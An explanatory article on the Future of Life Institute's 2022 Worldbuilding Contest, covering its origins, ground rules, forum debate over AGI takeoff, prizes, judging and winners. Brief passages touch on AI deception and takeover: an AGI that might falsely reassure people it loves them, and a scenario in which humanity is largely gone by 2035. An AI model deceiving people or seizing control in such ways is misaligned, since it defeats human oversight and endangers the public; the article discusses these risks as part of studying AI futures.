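# The Future of Life Institute's 2022 Worldbuilding Contest: rules, judging and results

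## What the contest asked for, and why (2019 to January 2022)

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) ran the Worldbuilding Contest in the first half of 2022. Entrants had to invent an Earth in 2045 where artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists and life is going well. They had to document that world in a timeline, two short stories, answers to a list of questions and a piece of art, film or music. FLI offered about $100,000 in prizes. Its *Worldbuilding competition* page lists 352 participants in 144 teams, from 44 countries.

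FLI is a nonprofit that has worked since 2014 on technologies that could do great good or great harm, including AI. Outsiders often know it as an "existential risk" organisation, one that tries to prevent human extinction and disasters of similar size. FLI called that description incomplete in its announcement of the contest, *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*. It said that reducing those risks was half of its mission and that it also wanted to promote uses of technology that benefit life. The contest came largely out of that second aim.

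Worldbuilding is the construction of a detailed and consistent fictional world, usually as a setting for stories. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz and a cofounder of FLI, used *Star Wars* to explain it in a podcast interview, Future of Life Institute's *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI’s Worldbuilding Contest* (2022). Under the rules of that world, travel faster than light is easy and AI is apparently hard, since the robots are only about as clever as people. The world also contains things that fit these rules, such as a desert planet with its own politics. A viewer who knows the world well would be surprised to see something from *Star Trek* in it. Film studios employ worldbuilders, and some universities teach worldbuilding. FLI wanted to apply the technique to the real world's future, and called a complete entry a worldbuild.

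AGI has no settled definition. Anna Yelizarova, who worked on the contest with Aguirre, gave the definition it used: AI that is "at least as good as a human in every task". Aguirre said that such AI could do most jobs, including intellectual ones, that productivity would soar, and that inventions would come from AGI directly or from people working with it.

### The 2019 summit

FLI had tried the method before, at the Augmented Intelligence Summit, held from 28 to 31 March 2019 on a conference campus in Scotts Valley, California. Aguirre remembered 40 or 50 people attending, from research, policy and business. According to FLI's event page, *Augmented Intelligence Summit*, the organisers wanted to test whether such a group could develop a "collective, concrete, realistic vision of a positive AI future".

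*AIS Program* (Gronlund, 2019) sets out the schedule. On the first evening, groups of five to seven would make up a character and imagine one day of that person's life in 2045. The next morning, each group would take one system, such as education or health care, and work out what had to be in place and how it had got there. In the afternoon, the whole room would merge the results into one timeline. "Red teams" would then attack the imagined world and "blue teams" would defend it. The third day had a role-playing simulation, followed by one-minute pitches for things people could do in the present to move towards such a world. Entries to the 2022 contest also included a day in the life and a timeline, but the contest had no red and blue teams. The nearest equivalent was a month of public comment on the finalists.

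Everyone at the summit worked on the same world, which the organisers had described beforehand in the Future of Life Institute's *Introduction to Earth 2045* (2019). In it, the United States, Europe and China each lead a sphere of influence. Very powerful AI systems under human direction keep the three spheres stable, hold a monopoly on nuclear weapons and stop anyone from building a rival superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any group of unaided humans. The world economy has grown tenfold since 2019. AI companies have signed a "Windfall Clause", a promise to give away part of any profits above a very high level, and a trust uses the money to benefit every person on Earth. But automation has caused severe social trouble, the Americans and Europeans regard China as a surveillance state, and AI-assisted attacks have killed people around the world.

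Aguirre later described the summit's ground rules as similar to the contest's. Both were set in the same year, with the same three powers and AGI in a world that has turned out fairly well. FLI did raise the bar for AGI in the contest. The summit's lexicon had used the term for systems that learn and reason flexibly over many domains, at varying levels of ability, which is much weaker than matching humans at everything. The larger change was that FLI asked the 2022 entrants to explain how AGI stayed under control, what kept the great powers at peace and how the wealth was shared, whereas the organisers in 2019 had given participants the answers.

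Aguirre said in the FLI podcast that one idea from the organisers' world, Earth 2045, had led to two published papers, and he doubted that FLI would have thought along those lines without the worldbuilding. The idea was a personal AI assistant with a fiduciary duty to its user. A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or financial adviser, must by law act in a client's interest. If a user asks the assistant to commit an obvious crime, it refuses and tries to dissuade the user, but it doesn't report them. In the document's timeline, a company introduces these assistants as a marketing concept in 2029, and by 2032 the EU and the US have adopted standards for them and nearly everyone has one.

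Aguirre did not name the papers, but two fit. *AI loyalty* (Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues, 2020) called an AI system loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest, makes the remaining ones visible and puts the user's interests first. (Gaia Dempsey, an augmented-reality entrepreneur, had co-organised the summit.) An assistant would fail this test if it seemed to shop on a user's behalf but steered purchases towards a vendor its maker favoured. Part of the paper's remedy was for companies to charge for access to the assistant, through a subscription or the price of a phone, rather than earn money from what it does for users. *AI Loyalty by Design* (Aguirre, Reiner and colleagues, 2021) discussed how governments and markets could encourage loyal systems or, in some settings, require them. The idea is still being discussed, for example in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*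 (2026), which cites both papers.

The story is decent but thin evidence that worldbuilding yields usable ideas. Participants could read a full definition of the assistants before they arrived, so the idea came from the organisers as they drafted the world, not from the four days of group exercises. Aguirre and colleagues also presented their concept as building on other people's proposal that the law should treat large technology companies as "information fiduciaries". The remaining evidence is Aguirre's testimony that having to fill in a concrete future pushed him towards a question he would otherwise have missed, which is believable but impossible to check.

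### Four goals

FLI said in its launch post that it wanted the contest to get people thinking about the future more positively, and to help FLI find ideas for its own policy work and projects, meet new collaborators and improve its messaging.

The Future of Life Institute wanted positive thinking because it believed that nobody can steer technology towards a good outcome without some idea of what that would be. It thought very little effort goes into working this out, while films and novels supply plenty of dystopias. Aguirre compared this to raising children. Parents have to imagine accidents to prevent them, but if they imagine nothing else, they will overlook what their children could gain. He conceded that the real 2045 would not match anybody's plan, but thought that people with a goal would end up nearer to it than people without one. Yelizarova added that hopeful futures are harder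 to write than bleak ones, because a detailed good world has to include answers to unsolved problems.

The policy goal followed from this, because a team that had to explain how its world avoided an arms race might describe a measure that FLI could investigate and then advocate for. FLI cited the 2019 summit as a precedent and wrote that several of its current policy initiatives had started there, but did not list them.

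FLI wanted to find collaborators beyond the people it already knew, who came largely from research on extreme risks and from effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good. It particularly lacked artists and writers. The *FLI January 2022 Newsletter* pitched the contest to economists, AI researchers, students, filmmakers, geopolitics experts and science-fiction enthusiasts.

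FLI's reasoning on messaging was the most developed of the four. An organisation that wants the public to take a danger seriously may describe it vividly, which makes the disaster easy to imagine. People then tend to react to the mere possibility of the disaster and neglect its probability, and they may come to oppose the technology altogether. FLI did not want that, since it hoped for the technology's benefits. One standard piece of advice is to accompany the warning with a message about solutions and a positive message. FLI argued that solutions alone are not enough, because telling people that much can be done to lower a risk gives them no reason to tolerate any of it, and that people also need to hear what they stand to gain. But FLI found the benefits of AGI difficult to put into words because so few people had thought about what a good future with AGI would consist of, and it hoped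 the winning entries would help describe them.

In January 2022, FLI had not yet settled how the entries would reach a public large enough to shift attitudes. It was considering working with screenwriters and film-makers, and having some of the stories published in major outlets.

### Plausible, aspirational, and seven ground rules

A world had to be plausible, aspirational and consistent with seven ground rules. The launch post referred readers to a passage headed "Your Mission" on the contest's website for the meaning of "plausible" and "aspirational". FLI explained on its own page about the competition that a plausible world is believable and internally consistent, and that entrants did not have to keep to the most probable scenarios. Aguirre added in the podcast that a world should obey the laws of physics and use technology that could exist by 2045. This standard is fairly permissive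 because it allows worlds that are consistent but very unlikely.

Aguirre described an aspirational world as one "that we would like to inhabit", without specifying who "we" are. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was more specific in a later newsletter announcing a follow-on scriptwriting contest. It wrote that writers should believe that most people would want to live in the future they describe, and that the world could get there from where it is now. Yelizarova said that even agreeing on a desirable future would be a huge challenge, and that FLI was collecting suggestions without pushing for any particular one.

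The ground rules fixed the outline of the world. In the podcast, Yelizarova explained the first three and Aguirre the rest.

| Ground rule | FLI's reason |
|---|---|
| The year is 2045. | Most people alive in 2022 could expect to see it, so it is easy to picture. In a much more distant world, entrants could reimagine almost everything. |
| AGI has existed for at least five years. | AI is a main focus of FLI's work, and FLI wanted AGI to be the one great change from the present. |
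| Technology is advancing fast, and AI is transforming one sector after another. | Specialists in any field can enter by imagining what AI does to that field. |
| The US, the EU and China maintain a steady but uneasy balance of power. | These were major centres of power in 2022. Keeping them spares entrants a start from a world government or from countless small powers. |
| India, Africa and South America are rising quickly as major players. | They advance too, on a map that stays close to today's. |
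| There have been no major wars or other global catastrophes, despite continuing difficulties. | FLI wanted to be conservative about change, and also a little positive. |
| The world is not dystopian and its future looks bright. | The contest was a search for futures worth aiming at, and fiction offers few of them. |

FLI had also used 2045 at the summit, and Yelizarova said it might try a more distant date another time. The second rule requires AGI to arrive by 2040 but sets no earliest date, so one team could give its characters five years of experience with AGI and another fifteen. Aguirre said of the last rule that fictional dystopias mostly grow out of attempts at utopia, and that readers are so used to this that a sincerely good world takes some adjustment to write.

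The rules look odd together because they combine an invention that can replace nearly all human labour with a political map from 2022. Some readers of the launch post objected that no plausible world could satisfy them all. On 21 January 2022, FLI added a note under the list describing the rules as assumptions that shift attention to "how exactly we might avoid power upsets, wars, and catastrophes as AGI arrives". On this reading, entrants took peace and stability in 2045 as given and had to find a path that leads there. In February, Aguirre likewise acknowledged a tension between the power of AGI and the familiarity of everything else, and said that resolving it was part of the job.

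### The four parts of an entry

The timeline ran from 2022 to 2045. For each year, a team had to give at least two events, such as an invention or a new treaty, and one data point, such as a change in gross domestic product or life expectancy. FLI would still judge a timeline with fewer than 23 completed years, but at a disadvantage, and would disqualify one with fewer than ten. The summit organisers' own timeline for Earth 2045 left five years blank.

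The second part consisted of two stories of 750 to 1,000 words, each about a day in someone's life in 2045. The stories could follow the same character or two different ones, anywhere in the world. Aguirre argued that fiction forces people to answer questions they can skip in abstract discussion. For example, a writer who puts a character in a self-driving car has to decide who owns it, what happens if the passenger has been drinking, and whether the car spies on them.

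For the third part, teams answered set questions, 14 of them in the launch post. Most answers had to stay under 250 words.

- *AI safety and the distribution of AI power.* Entrants had to explain how their world had kept AGI safe and controlled. They also had to say whether one system was much stronger than the rest, or a few were, or many stood at about the same level.
- *Arms races and government.* One question reads: "How has your world avoided major AI/AGI arms races and wars?" Another asked who holds national decision-making power in the US, the EU and China and how advanced AI had changed that; it alone had a limit of 500 words. A third dealt with changes in how countries govern new technologies.
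- *Wealth, health and rights.* Teams had to state whether wealth was more or less equal than in 2022, and by how much, in terms of the Gini coefficient, a measure that runs from 0 when everyone has the same to 1 when one person has everything. They also gave life expectancies for the richest 1% and the poorest 20%. Two further questions took the rights in the United Nations declaration and asked which of them people enjoyed more securely than in 2022 and which less, first in the US and then in a country of the team's choice.
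- *Institutions and technology.* Here FLI wanted a major problem that AI had solved, a new social institution, an important new technology other than AI, and an account of how AI had transformed one sector.
- *Fulfilment.* The last question was about a notable trend in how people find it.

Several of these questions imply trade-offs. FLI asked, for example, which rights had fared worse, so it was awkward to submit a world where everything had improved.

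*2045 World Build Contest* (Di Berardo, 2022) reports that the entry from the Millennium Project, a futures research organisation, answered 13 questions. *Team Harmonic AGI's Answers*, by another entrant, Harmonic AGI Team, also gives the number as 13 and adds that teams wrote as if from the year 2045. Perhaps the entry form combined the two questions on rights.

The fourth part was an original piece in a medium other than text, such as a picture, a video or music. Video and music could last no more than five minutes, and the team had to make the piece after the contest opened on 1 January 2022. Yelizarova explained that FLI required it because the rest of the entry already involved so much writing. Under the launch post, some people who were confident in their writing complained that they had no talent for anything else, and one planned to type prompts into an online image generator until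 it produced something decent. Others replied that written fiction alone would not attract a wide audience, and that FLI was encouraging teams anyway.

An entry took a lot of work. A timeline covering all 24 years from 2022 to 2045 needed 72 items, and one covering 23 years, enough to avoid a penalty, needed 69. The stories came to between 1,500 and 2,000 words. Thirteen answers of up to 250 words and one of up to 500 allowed another 3,750. A team could write well over 5,000 words of prose in addition to the timeline and the drawn or filmed material.

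FLI also required the parts of each entry to be consistent with one another. Suppose, as an invented example, that a team decides a Compute Registry in Nairobi keeps the peace in its world. This international body lists every large data centre and sends inspectors to them. The timeline then needs a founding date, perhaps 2031, and an earlier event that frightened governments into signing. A later data point could give the share of the world's AI chips on the register. The team can use the Registry as its answer on arms races and as its new social institution, but its answer on national power has to reflect that the US, the EU and China have each given up some of their power. One story might follow an inspector who waits most of a day in a lobby outside Chongqing because local officials are slow to issue a pass, which would fit a steady but uneasy balance of power. The media piece could be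 the Registry's recruitment film.

Mistakes show up quickly in this structure. If the inspector recalls joining in 2028, the story contradicts the timeline. If a teenager in the second story trains a powerful AI in a garage unnoticed, the team has to rewrite either the story or its account of how the world stayed safe.

### The worldbuild.ai site

The contest website, worldbuild.ai, had the rules, deadlines, prizes and a page of frequently asked questions. Visitors could also find worldbuilding workshops and help finding teammates there. People could ask FLI questions by email or on its Discord server, where they could also meet possible partners. Teams copied FLI's timeline template, filled it in and uploaded it with their entry.

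The site later displayed the worlds. The Millennium Project's entry had its own numbered page, which Di Berardo described to readers in May 2022. The page presented the timeline, the two stories, the answers and a five-minute video, in that order. A link at the top led to a form where any visitor could send FLI an opinion of that world.

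## The argument over whether the rules allowed a plausible world

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced the contest in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that drew 55 comments. Some readers congratulated FLI or asked practical questions. In the longest comments, readers argued over whether anyone could write a plausible world within the ground rules, and whether FLI should want the results.

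### Five years of AGI and the same great powers

Much of the dispute was about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People who expect a fast takeoff think it will last months or less, usually because an AI that can do AI research would improve itself, and each improved version would make the next improvement faster. Some expect this to end in a singularity, a point at which change becomes so fast that nobody can predict much about the world after it.

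The commenter who opened the argument strongly expected superintelligence, and with it a singularity, within a couple of years of AGI. Under the rules, however, AGI has existed for at least five years by 2045, and the US, the EU and China still maintain a balance of power. The commenter concluded that no story could both obey the rules and be plausible. Another reader liked using fiction to explore the future but feared that stories set in this world would teach people wrong assumptions. A participant also disputed the rule that technology is advancing rapidly, arguing that science would be essentially finished after a singularity, so progress a few years later would be very slow.

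Aguirre replied for FLI that he had wanted a scenario that was "interesting (AGI) but not too interesting". He conceded it was arguably conservative about the power of AGI. FLI had kept the rest of the world close to the present in the spirit of varying one thing at a time, and did not claim this was the most likely outcome. He added that superintelligence would not necessarily bring a singularity, and that Metaculus, a website that pools many people's forecasts, put the probability of a takeoff longer than 60 months at about 20%. FLI hoped to try more radical assumptions in later projects.

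One commenter thought the Metaculus figure was close to random. The commenter argued that betting on distant events ties up credit for years, so only fools would do it, and that people who expect a singularity have no use for points that will be meaningless afterwards. Aguirre pointed out that Metaculus forecasters stake nothing, and said that most of the best ones knew the arguments about AI. The commenter checked and apologised for the mistake about stakes, but still objected that Metaculus was less than ten years old, so people who mostly forecast decades ahead would have no track record.

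Even at face value, the 20% figure supports FLI less than it seems to, because it covers only the length of the takeoff. The rules also exclude major wars and upsets in the balance of power, so the chance of meeting all the conditions must be lower. But FLI had not asked for the most probable worlds, and a one-in-twenty chance may be enough to make a world plausible. Part of the disagreement was over what "implausible" meant. When someone wrote that a future without unexpected power upsets seemed a bit implausible even with no singularity, the reply was that this was wrong if the word meant a probability under 5%.

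The harshest critic was Czynski, a forum user, who argued that an AGI with any ability to improve itself would take off in months, probably weeks, and would transform the whole economy at once rather than sector by sector. Czynski said the rules therefore described "no takeoff at all" and assumed the economist Robin Hanson's view, in which AI advances in small steps, many groups borrow from one another, and the first AGI has many near-equals. Czynski thought the history of machine learning was evidence against this view, because most of the big advances had come from one company, DeepMind. That claim was already doubtful in 2022, because the transformer, the design behind modern language models, came from another part of Google, and GPT-3 came from OpenAI.

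Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggested a way to reconcile the five years after AGI with a singularity. Because "AGI" is a vague term, a team could apply it to the AI that exists seven years before the singularity. A story set five years later would then describe a society two years before the singularity. Czynski answered that even a slow takeoff would look nothing like the contest's world, and Shah responded with a calculation.

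Shah took his definition of a slow takeoff from an influential post by someone who expected one: the world economy doubles over eight years before it first doubles over two. Doubling in eight years takes average growth of about 9% a year (1.09⁸ ≈ 2), which Shah called roughly double the rate at the time. (Wagner, another commenter, put world growth at about 3%, which would make 9% triple the rate.) Growth speeds up during the eight years, and Shah supposed that it reaches 9% halfway through. If "AGI" means the AI that exists at that point, four years of the doubling remain. The two-year doubling can only begin after those four years, and it has to finish before the economy first doubles in six months, which in turn happens before the singularity. That leaves more than six years between AGI and the singularity, and the rules require only five.

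Shah gave no calendar dates, but an example with AGI in 2039 might run as follows.

| Years | World economy | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2035 to 2043 | Doubles in eight years; AGI arrives in 2039 | 9% |
| 2043 to 2045 | Doubles in two years | 41% |
| After 2045 | Doubles in six months | 300% |

The arithmetic is sound, and it answers the claim that five years of AGI without a singularity is possible only if there is no takeoff. It gives much less support to the plausibility of the rule about the great powers. During the two-year doubling just before the story takes place, the world economy grows by about 41% a year, while China grew by around 10% a year in its boom decades. Czynski replied that even the eight-year doubling would cause massive disruption. It is hard to picture three blocs keeping a steady balance through the two-year one. Shah's answer also needs a looser definition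 of AGI than FLI's. AI that matched humans at every task would probably push growth well past the 9% a year of the eight-year doubling, unless it was very expensive to run or slow to spread.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had published a forecast of AI progress in 2021, sketched a world in the thread that might satisfy all the rules without contradiction. In it, AGI already has mature technology, but humans have asked it to release the technology slowly to spare them the shock. AGI holds the real power but follows human wishes. Since people still want the US, the EU and China to matter, it leaves many decisions to them, and gradually more to governments in Africa and South America. Kokotajlo asked whether FLI would accept this reading of the rules.

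Jackson Wagner, who later entered the contest, thought that Kokotajlo was already doing what FLI wanted, and Aguirre agreed with most of Wagner's comment. Wagner also suggested that AI might stall at about human level, or that governments might cooperate to slow it down. A team could also describe a world heading for disaster by 2050 and stop the timeline in 2045, while everything still looked good. Wagner thought such a future was quite likely, but that submitting it would go against the spirit of the contest.

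Wagner also imagined inventing a perfectly aligned superintelligence, one that pursued the goals its maker intended, and asking it for 15% annual growth for thirty years and no big wars. Czynski called it absurd to suppose that this would leave world politics intact, and predicted that a second or third developer would soon release an AGI with fewer restraints. Another commenter, Robert Kralisch, thought a true AGI could stop its rivals without much upheaval. Czynski was surely right that world politics would not survive such growth intact, since it would make the world economy about 66 times as large. Kralisch's reply answers the objection about rivals, but a single system would then decide who could build another AGI, and the balance between the US, the EU and China would exist only because that system allowed it.

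So a team could satisfy the rules, at least in principle. One commenter, who planned to enter and assumed that AGI would emerge abruptly and be very hard to control, found the five-year condition trivial to meet. But the rules excluded most of the futures the critics expected, and the solutions that took fast takeoff seriously tended to keep the great powers in place only by moving the real power elsewhere.

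### "Easy mode"

Kokotajlo accepted the request for a good future that would appeal to most people, but he worried about how entrants would reach it. Whether AI turns out well depends partly on things nobody can do much about, such as the speed of takeoff, the difficulty of alignment, and whether a small accident gives warning before a large one. He expected entrants who needed a happy ending to assume convenient values for these. Plans drawn from their stories would then fail if the real values were different.

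He compared it to asking people in January 2020 for optimistic stories about COVID. They would write about a virus that was less infectious and less deadly than the real one, masks and vaccines that worked better, and a public that obeyed lockdowns more closely. A government that relied on these stories might choose a lockdown too mild to control the virus, which would save few lives but still do most of the damage to the economy and people's mental health that an effective lockdown would.

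The distortion arises even when nobody cheats. Suppose, with invented numbers, that alignment has a 20% chance of being easy, and that the future goes well 80% of the time if it is easy and 10% of the time if it is hard. The probability of a good future with easy alignment is then 16%, and that of a good future with hard alignment is 8%. Alignment would therefore be easy in two thirds of good futures, even though it has only a 20% chance of being easy overall.

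Kokotajlo proposed that FLI explain the problem to entrants and have the judges mark down worlds that seemed to be "playing on easy mode". He wanted teams to start from realistic background conditions and then show what people do to reach a good result. Those actions could be extremely difficult, he argued, because even a difficult plan gives people something to work towards, and nobody can choose whether alignment is easy. He thought it was even more important to warn anyone who later tried to learn from the entries.

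Aguirre "totally" agreed that the interesting part is how things go well through people's choices rather than luck, and said FLI would consider adjusting the rules. In its note of 21 January, FLI addressed this only slightly and did not mention takeoff speed or the difficulty of alignment. Wagner called the criticism fair and expected some teams to write that alignment had proved surprisingly easy. He still saw value in working out what a good outcome would look like, and half-jokingly suggested a second contest about how everything could go wrong.

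Wagner became a finalist, and in June 2022 he recommended his favourites among the other entries in *Here are the finalists from FLI’s $100K Worldbuilding Contest*. He also returned to the launch thread, where he wrote that he was surprised by how dystopian and pessimistic many of the stories were, with a lot of gloom about giant corporations and the climate. Most were not pessimistic about alignment, and it seemed to him that many contestants did not realise it was a frightening and difficult problem. He admitted that his own entry also made things easy, by having new institutions spread without much effort.

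This is one contestant's impression, without a count, and it covers only finalists. Within those limits, it supports Kokotajlo's view on alignment, but for a different reason. He had pictured writers adjusting how hard alignment was to get a happy ending, while Wagner described writers who hadn't noticed that it was hard at all. A judging rule would do little for these writers unless FLI also taught them about the problem.

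Kokotajlo later helped write *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario that aims to describe what is likely rather than what anyone wants. His co-author Scott Alexander said on the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *2027 Intelligence Explosion* that they were trying to be right. In a passage that Marcus quotes in *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, little of humanity remains by 2035 except stored genomes and brain scans.

### Familiar futures, and fiction as evidence

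Czynski objected to the purpose of the contest as well as its rules, and called all four of FLI's goals bad. Czynski drew on *Eutopia is Scary*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who used "eutopia" to mean a truly good future. Yudkowsky wrote that Benjamin Franklin would probably agree that life had improved since his day, but that the present would also amaze, disgust and frighten him. Yudkowsky argued that a eutopia should likewise frighten people now. Czynski concluded that FLI was asking for a lie when it asked for a world that was both good and recognisable, and warned that the public might believe the lie or, worse, that FLI might believe it and set its priorities accordingly.

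Wagner replied that the contest was about 2045, not the final state of civilisation. He thought that if people solved alignment, they would probably ask AGI to take them slowly to a stranger world. He also asked how anyone should describe a eutopia if every appealing description counts as a lie. Its supporters, he said, could keep quiet about where they were taking humanity, invent something pleasant, or stress the horror until everybody demanded a different future. He thought it more honest to convey that the future would be good and a little strange.

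Czynski thought the option of keeping quiet was roughly correct, except that no existing elite wanted such a future either. Czynski added that a good life for beings very different from present humans might not sound attractive in present-day language. That seems right in general, but it is a weaker objection to a contest set only 23 years ahead.

The rest of the dispute was about whether writing unlikely stories was worthwhile. Kokotajlo shared the worry about propaganda and said he would enthusiastically support the contest without its unrealistic constraints. Wagner agreed that a good outcome matching all the rules was unlikely, but he thought any good outcome from AGI was unlikely. He saw nothing wrong with a story about an outcome that had a 30% chance, though a story about one with a 0.001% chance could mislead readers into thinking it more probable than it was. Even then, a very specific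 story could be useful as a description of a goal. His example was a private rocket company that plans to win NASA contracts, build reusable rockets, earn money from satellite internet and eventually colonise Mars. Such a plan sounds like science fiction at first, but the people working on it can use it to decide what to do next.

Kokotajlo replied that the two of them now basically agreed. The rocket example is weaker than it looks, however, because people remember the improbable plans that worked and forget the rest. A rocket company also finds out fairly quickly when its plan is wrong, because the rocket explodes or customers don't buy, whereas a plan for keeping AGI under control may not be tested until it is too late to change it. Wagner himself raised the risk that if the most realistic route to a good 2045 was politically unacceptable, such as a small secret group controlling AGI,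 entrants might avoid it and write about a nicer route that would probably fail.

On policy, Czynski argued that choosing projects on the evidence of fiction is harmful even when the fiction is realistic. This is correct if "evidence" means a reason to think that a measure will work. A story in which an international inspectorate prevents an arms race is not evidence that a real one would. But FLI meant to investigate a policy from an entry before promoting it, so the story would only supply the idea, and the evidence would have to come from the investigation.

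Of these complaints, only the charge that the rules were contradictory would have spoiled the contest as an exercise, since a team can learn a good deal from making an improbable world consistent. Kokotajlo's own sketch is a fair answer to that charge. He and Czynski foresaw trouble if someone took a treaty or slogan from an entry and forgot the conditions under which it had worked. FLI could not dismiss this risk, because it wanted ideas for policy and messaging, and it still says on its competition page that it hopes the worlds will inspire real initiatives.

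## Prizes, judging and results (January to July 2022)

The Future of Life Institute's launch post listed 18 ranked prizes and up to five more that the judges could award at their discretion. Aguirre explained in the podcast that the judges could, for example, give $2,000 to a film they loved even if the rest of the entry was not a winner.

| Prize | Number | Each, for one person | Each, for a team of five | Total, all single winners | Total, all teams of five |
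|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | $20,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Second | 2 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Third | 5 | $2,000 | $4,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Fourth | 10 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Discretionary | up to 5 | up to $2,000 | up to $4,000 | up to $10,000 | up to $20,000 |
| All prizes | up to 23 | | | $70,000 | $140,000 |

The columns for teams include a bonus. Aguirre thought people would enjoy the work more and get more done together, but that splitting a fixed prize would discourage them from teaming up, so FLI offered larger prizes to larger teams. His one example in the Future of Life Institute podcast was a team of five, whose prize doubled. A person who won first prize alone would get $20,000, and a team of five would get $40,000. Divided evenly, that is $8,000 each, compared with $4,000 without the bonus.

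A person who took on four partners still gave up 60% of what the same prize would have paid them alone, so the team had to be two and a half times as likely to win for sharing to make sense financially. That may not have been hard to achieve for a policy researcher who could neither draw nor write fiction.

Sources give different figures for the size of the fund. FLI promised "$100,000+" in the launch post but "up to $100,000" on its competition page, and *FLI March 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) also used the second version. *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI* (IEEE Spectrum, 2022) reported "up to $140,000". The bonus probably explains the difference. The prizes come to $70,000 if every winner enters alone and $140,000 if every winner is a team of five, and $100,000 is a round number in between. This inference assumes that the bonus stopped at doubling and also applied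 to the discretionary prizes, neither of which Aguirre mentioned. If it is right, "up to $100,000" understated the maximum, because teams of five in the top three places alone would have raised the total to $110,000.

### From 144 entries to 20 finalists

FLI accepted entries from 1 January to 15 April 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine in the middle of this period, and Jones conceded in the March newsletter that it might seem harder than ever to think positively about the future. He described the challenge as envisioning a "scientifically and geopolitically realistic world" that people could reach in the next 20 years. This description sounds stricter than FLI's definition of plausibility, and came less than three weeks before the deadline.

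The 144 teams had 352 members, an average of about 2.4 each. At most 52 teams can have had five or more members, since one member per team leaves 208 others, and each team of that size needs at least four of them. *FLI June 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) mentioned "hundreds of applications", and the finalists' worlds were numbered as high as 429. Perhaps the numbering included forms that people started but never submitted.

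In February, Yelizarova had said the judges would take a month to pick 20 finalists. In the *FLI April 2022 Newsletter*, Jones (2022) described an extra stage, in which reviewers would go through all the applications and pass the best ones to the judges. He did not say who the reviewers were or how many entries they would pass on. A filter like this was probably unavoidable. If every team wrote 5,000 words, the judges would have had 720,000 words to read in a month, along with about 10,000 timeline items and all the pictures, music and videos. But it means some teams may have been eliminated without any judge seeing their work. FLI's project page does not list the judges or give a scoring scheme.

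According to the *FLI May 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022), FLI announced the finalists and five honourable mentions in mid-May. The judges could award up to five discretionary prizes, which may have gone to the honourable mentions, though Jones did not connect the two.

About one team in seven became a finalist. The choice of finalists mattered most for the prize money, because FLI had 18 ranked prizes for 20 finalists and nearly all of them could expect to win something. The public had no part in this choice and could read and comment on the worlds only after the other 124 teams had lost their chance at a ranked prize.

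### Public feedback and the press

Each finalist's page had a feedback form, and the comments went to FLI, the judges and the world's creators. Jones asked readers which worlds they found plausible and which they found aspirational, and he expected everyone to have a different opinion. Under the plan Yelizarova set out in February, the public would have a month to vote and comment, and the judges would use the response to rank the finalists. She did not say how much weight the public response would carry, so it is unclear whether a popular world could overtake one the judges preferred.

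IEEE Spectrum published its article during this month. Yelizarova told the magazine that FLI was "not trying to push utopia" and that the worlds still had conflicts and struggles. The reporter also corresponded with two finalists. Rebecca Rapple of Portland, Oregon, had worked alone on a world in which an AGI called TAI is connected to almost everyone's brain. Conrad Whitaker, Dexter Findley and Tracey Kamande, a team from Nairobi, had imagined AGIs that people bring up like children.

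The article is friendly and informative. Its subheading calls plausibility one of the contest's biggest challenges, but it quotes only Yelizarova and the finalists, and no outside expert assesses either world. Some of the contestants' institutions also published notices, including the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University, where the finalist Julian Dreiman had been a fellow. In its notice, Dreiman said that many people look to FLI on AI ethics and governance, and that it "has a lot of sway as a think tank".

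### How far the judges could test plausibility

A careful judge could check whether an entry was internally consistent. Judges and commenters with the right background could also spot a machine that broke the laws of physics or an institution that nobody would have a reason to join.

The judges had no comparable way to check each entry's central claim, that its AGI had stayed safe. Nobody in 2022 knew how to guarantee this, so they could only decide whether the explanation sounded reasonable. For example, *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI* reports that humans in Rapple's world do not directly control TAI, but trust it, and that it has told them it loves every soul. An AGI that wanted to deceive people could say the same. The entry broke none of the ground rules and may have had a better argument elsewhere, but it reached the last 20 with an answer that many safety researchers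 would have found alarming.

The amount of detail also made plausibility harder to judge. A full timeline had at least 48 events. If each had a 90% chance of happening, independently of the others, the chance of all of them happening would be 0.9⁴⁸, or about 0.6%. A low probability did not disqualify an entry, but people tend to find a story more convincing as it becomes more specific, even though each added event makes the whole story less likely. How real a world felt to a reader was therefore a poor guide to how likely it was.

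Organised criticism, like that of the summit's red teams, would have helped, because visitors to the contest website could read whichever worlds they liked and did not have to look for faults. FLI announced one overall ranking, and the newsletter included no reasons for it. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the judges marked down "easy mode" worlds, as Kokotajlo had proposed, or how they compared a believable but modest world with a thrilling and improbable one.

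### The winners

FLI had planned to announce the results on 15 June. In May, IEEE Spectrum and the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER, 2022), which had researchers on one of the finalist teams, still gave that date. By 22 June, the date had moved to 30 June, according to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Former Hackworth Fellow Envisions the Future of AI*. The winners' institutions published their news on 30 June and FLI's newsletter followed on 1 July, but none of them explained the delay.

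The first eight rows below come from the episode notes for *Imagine A World* (2023), a Future of Life Institute podcast series about what FLI called the eight winning entries.

| Place | World | Team |
|---|---|---|
| First | *To Light* | Mako Yass |
| Second | *Core Central* | Seven researchers from CSER and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, both at Cambridge |
| Second, according to the notes | *Peace Through Prophecy* | Jackson Wagner, Diana Gurvich and Holly Oatley |
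| Second, according to the notes | *Crossing Points* | Elaine Czech, Vanessa Hanschke, Tashi Namgyal, Susan Lechelt and Nicol Ogston |
| Third | *AI for the People* | Chi Rainer Bornfree, Micah White and J.R. Harris |
| Third | *Hall of Mirrors* | Michael Vassar, Matija Franklin and Bryce Hidysmith |
| Third | *Computing Counsel* | Mark L, Patrick B and Natalia C |
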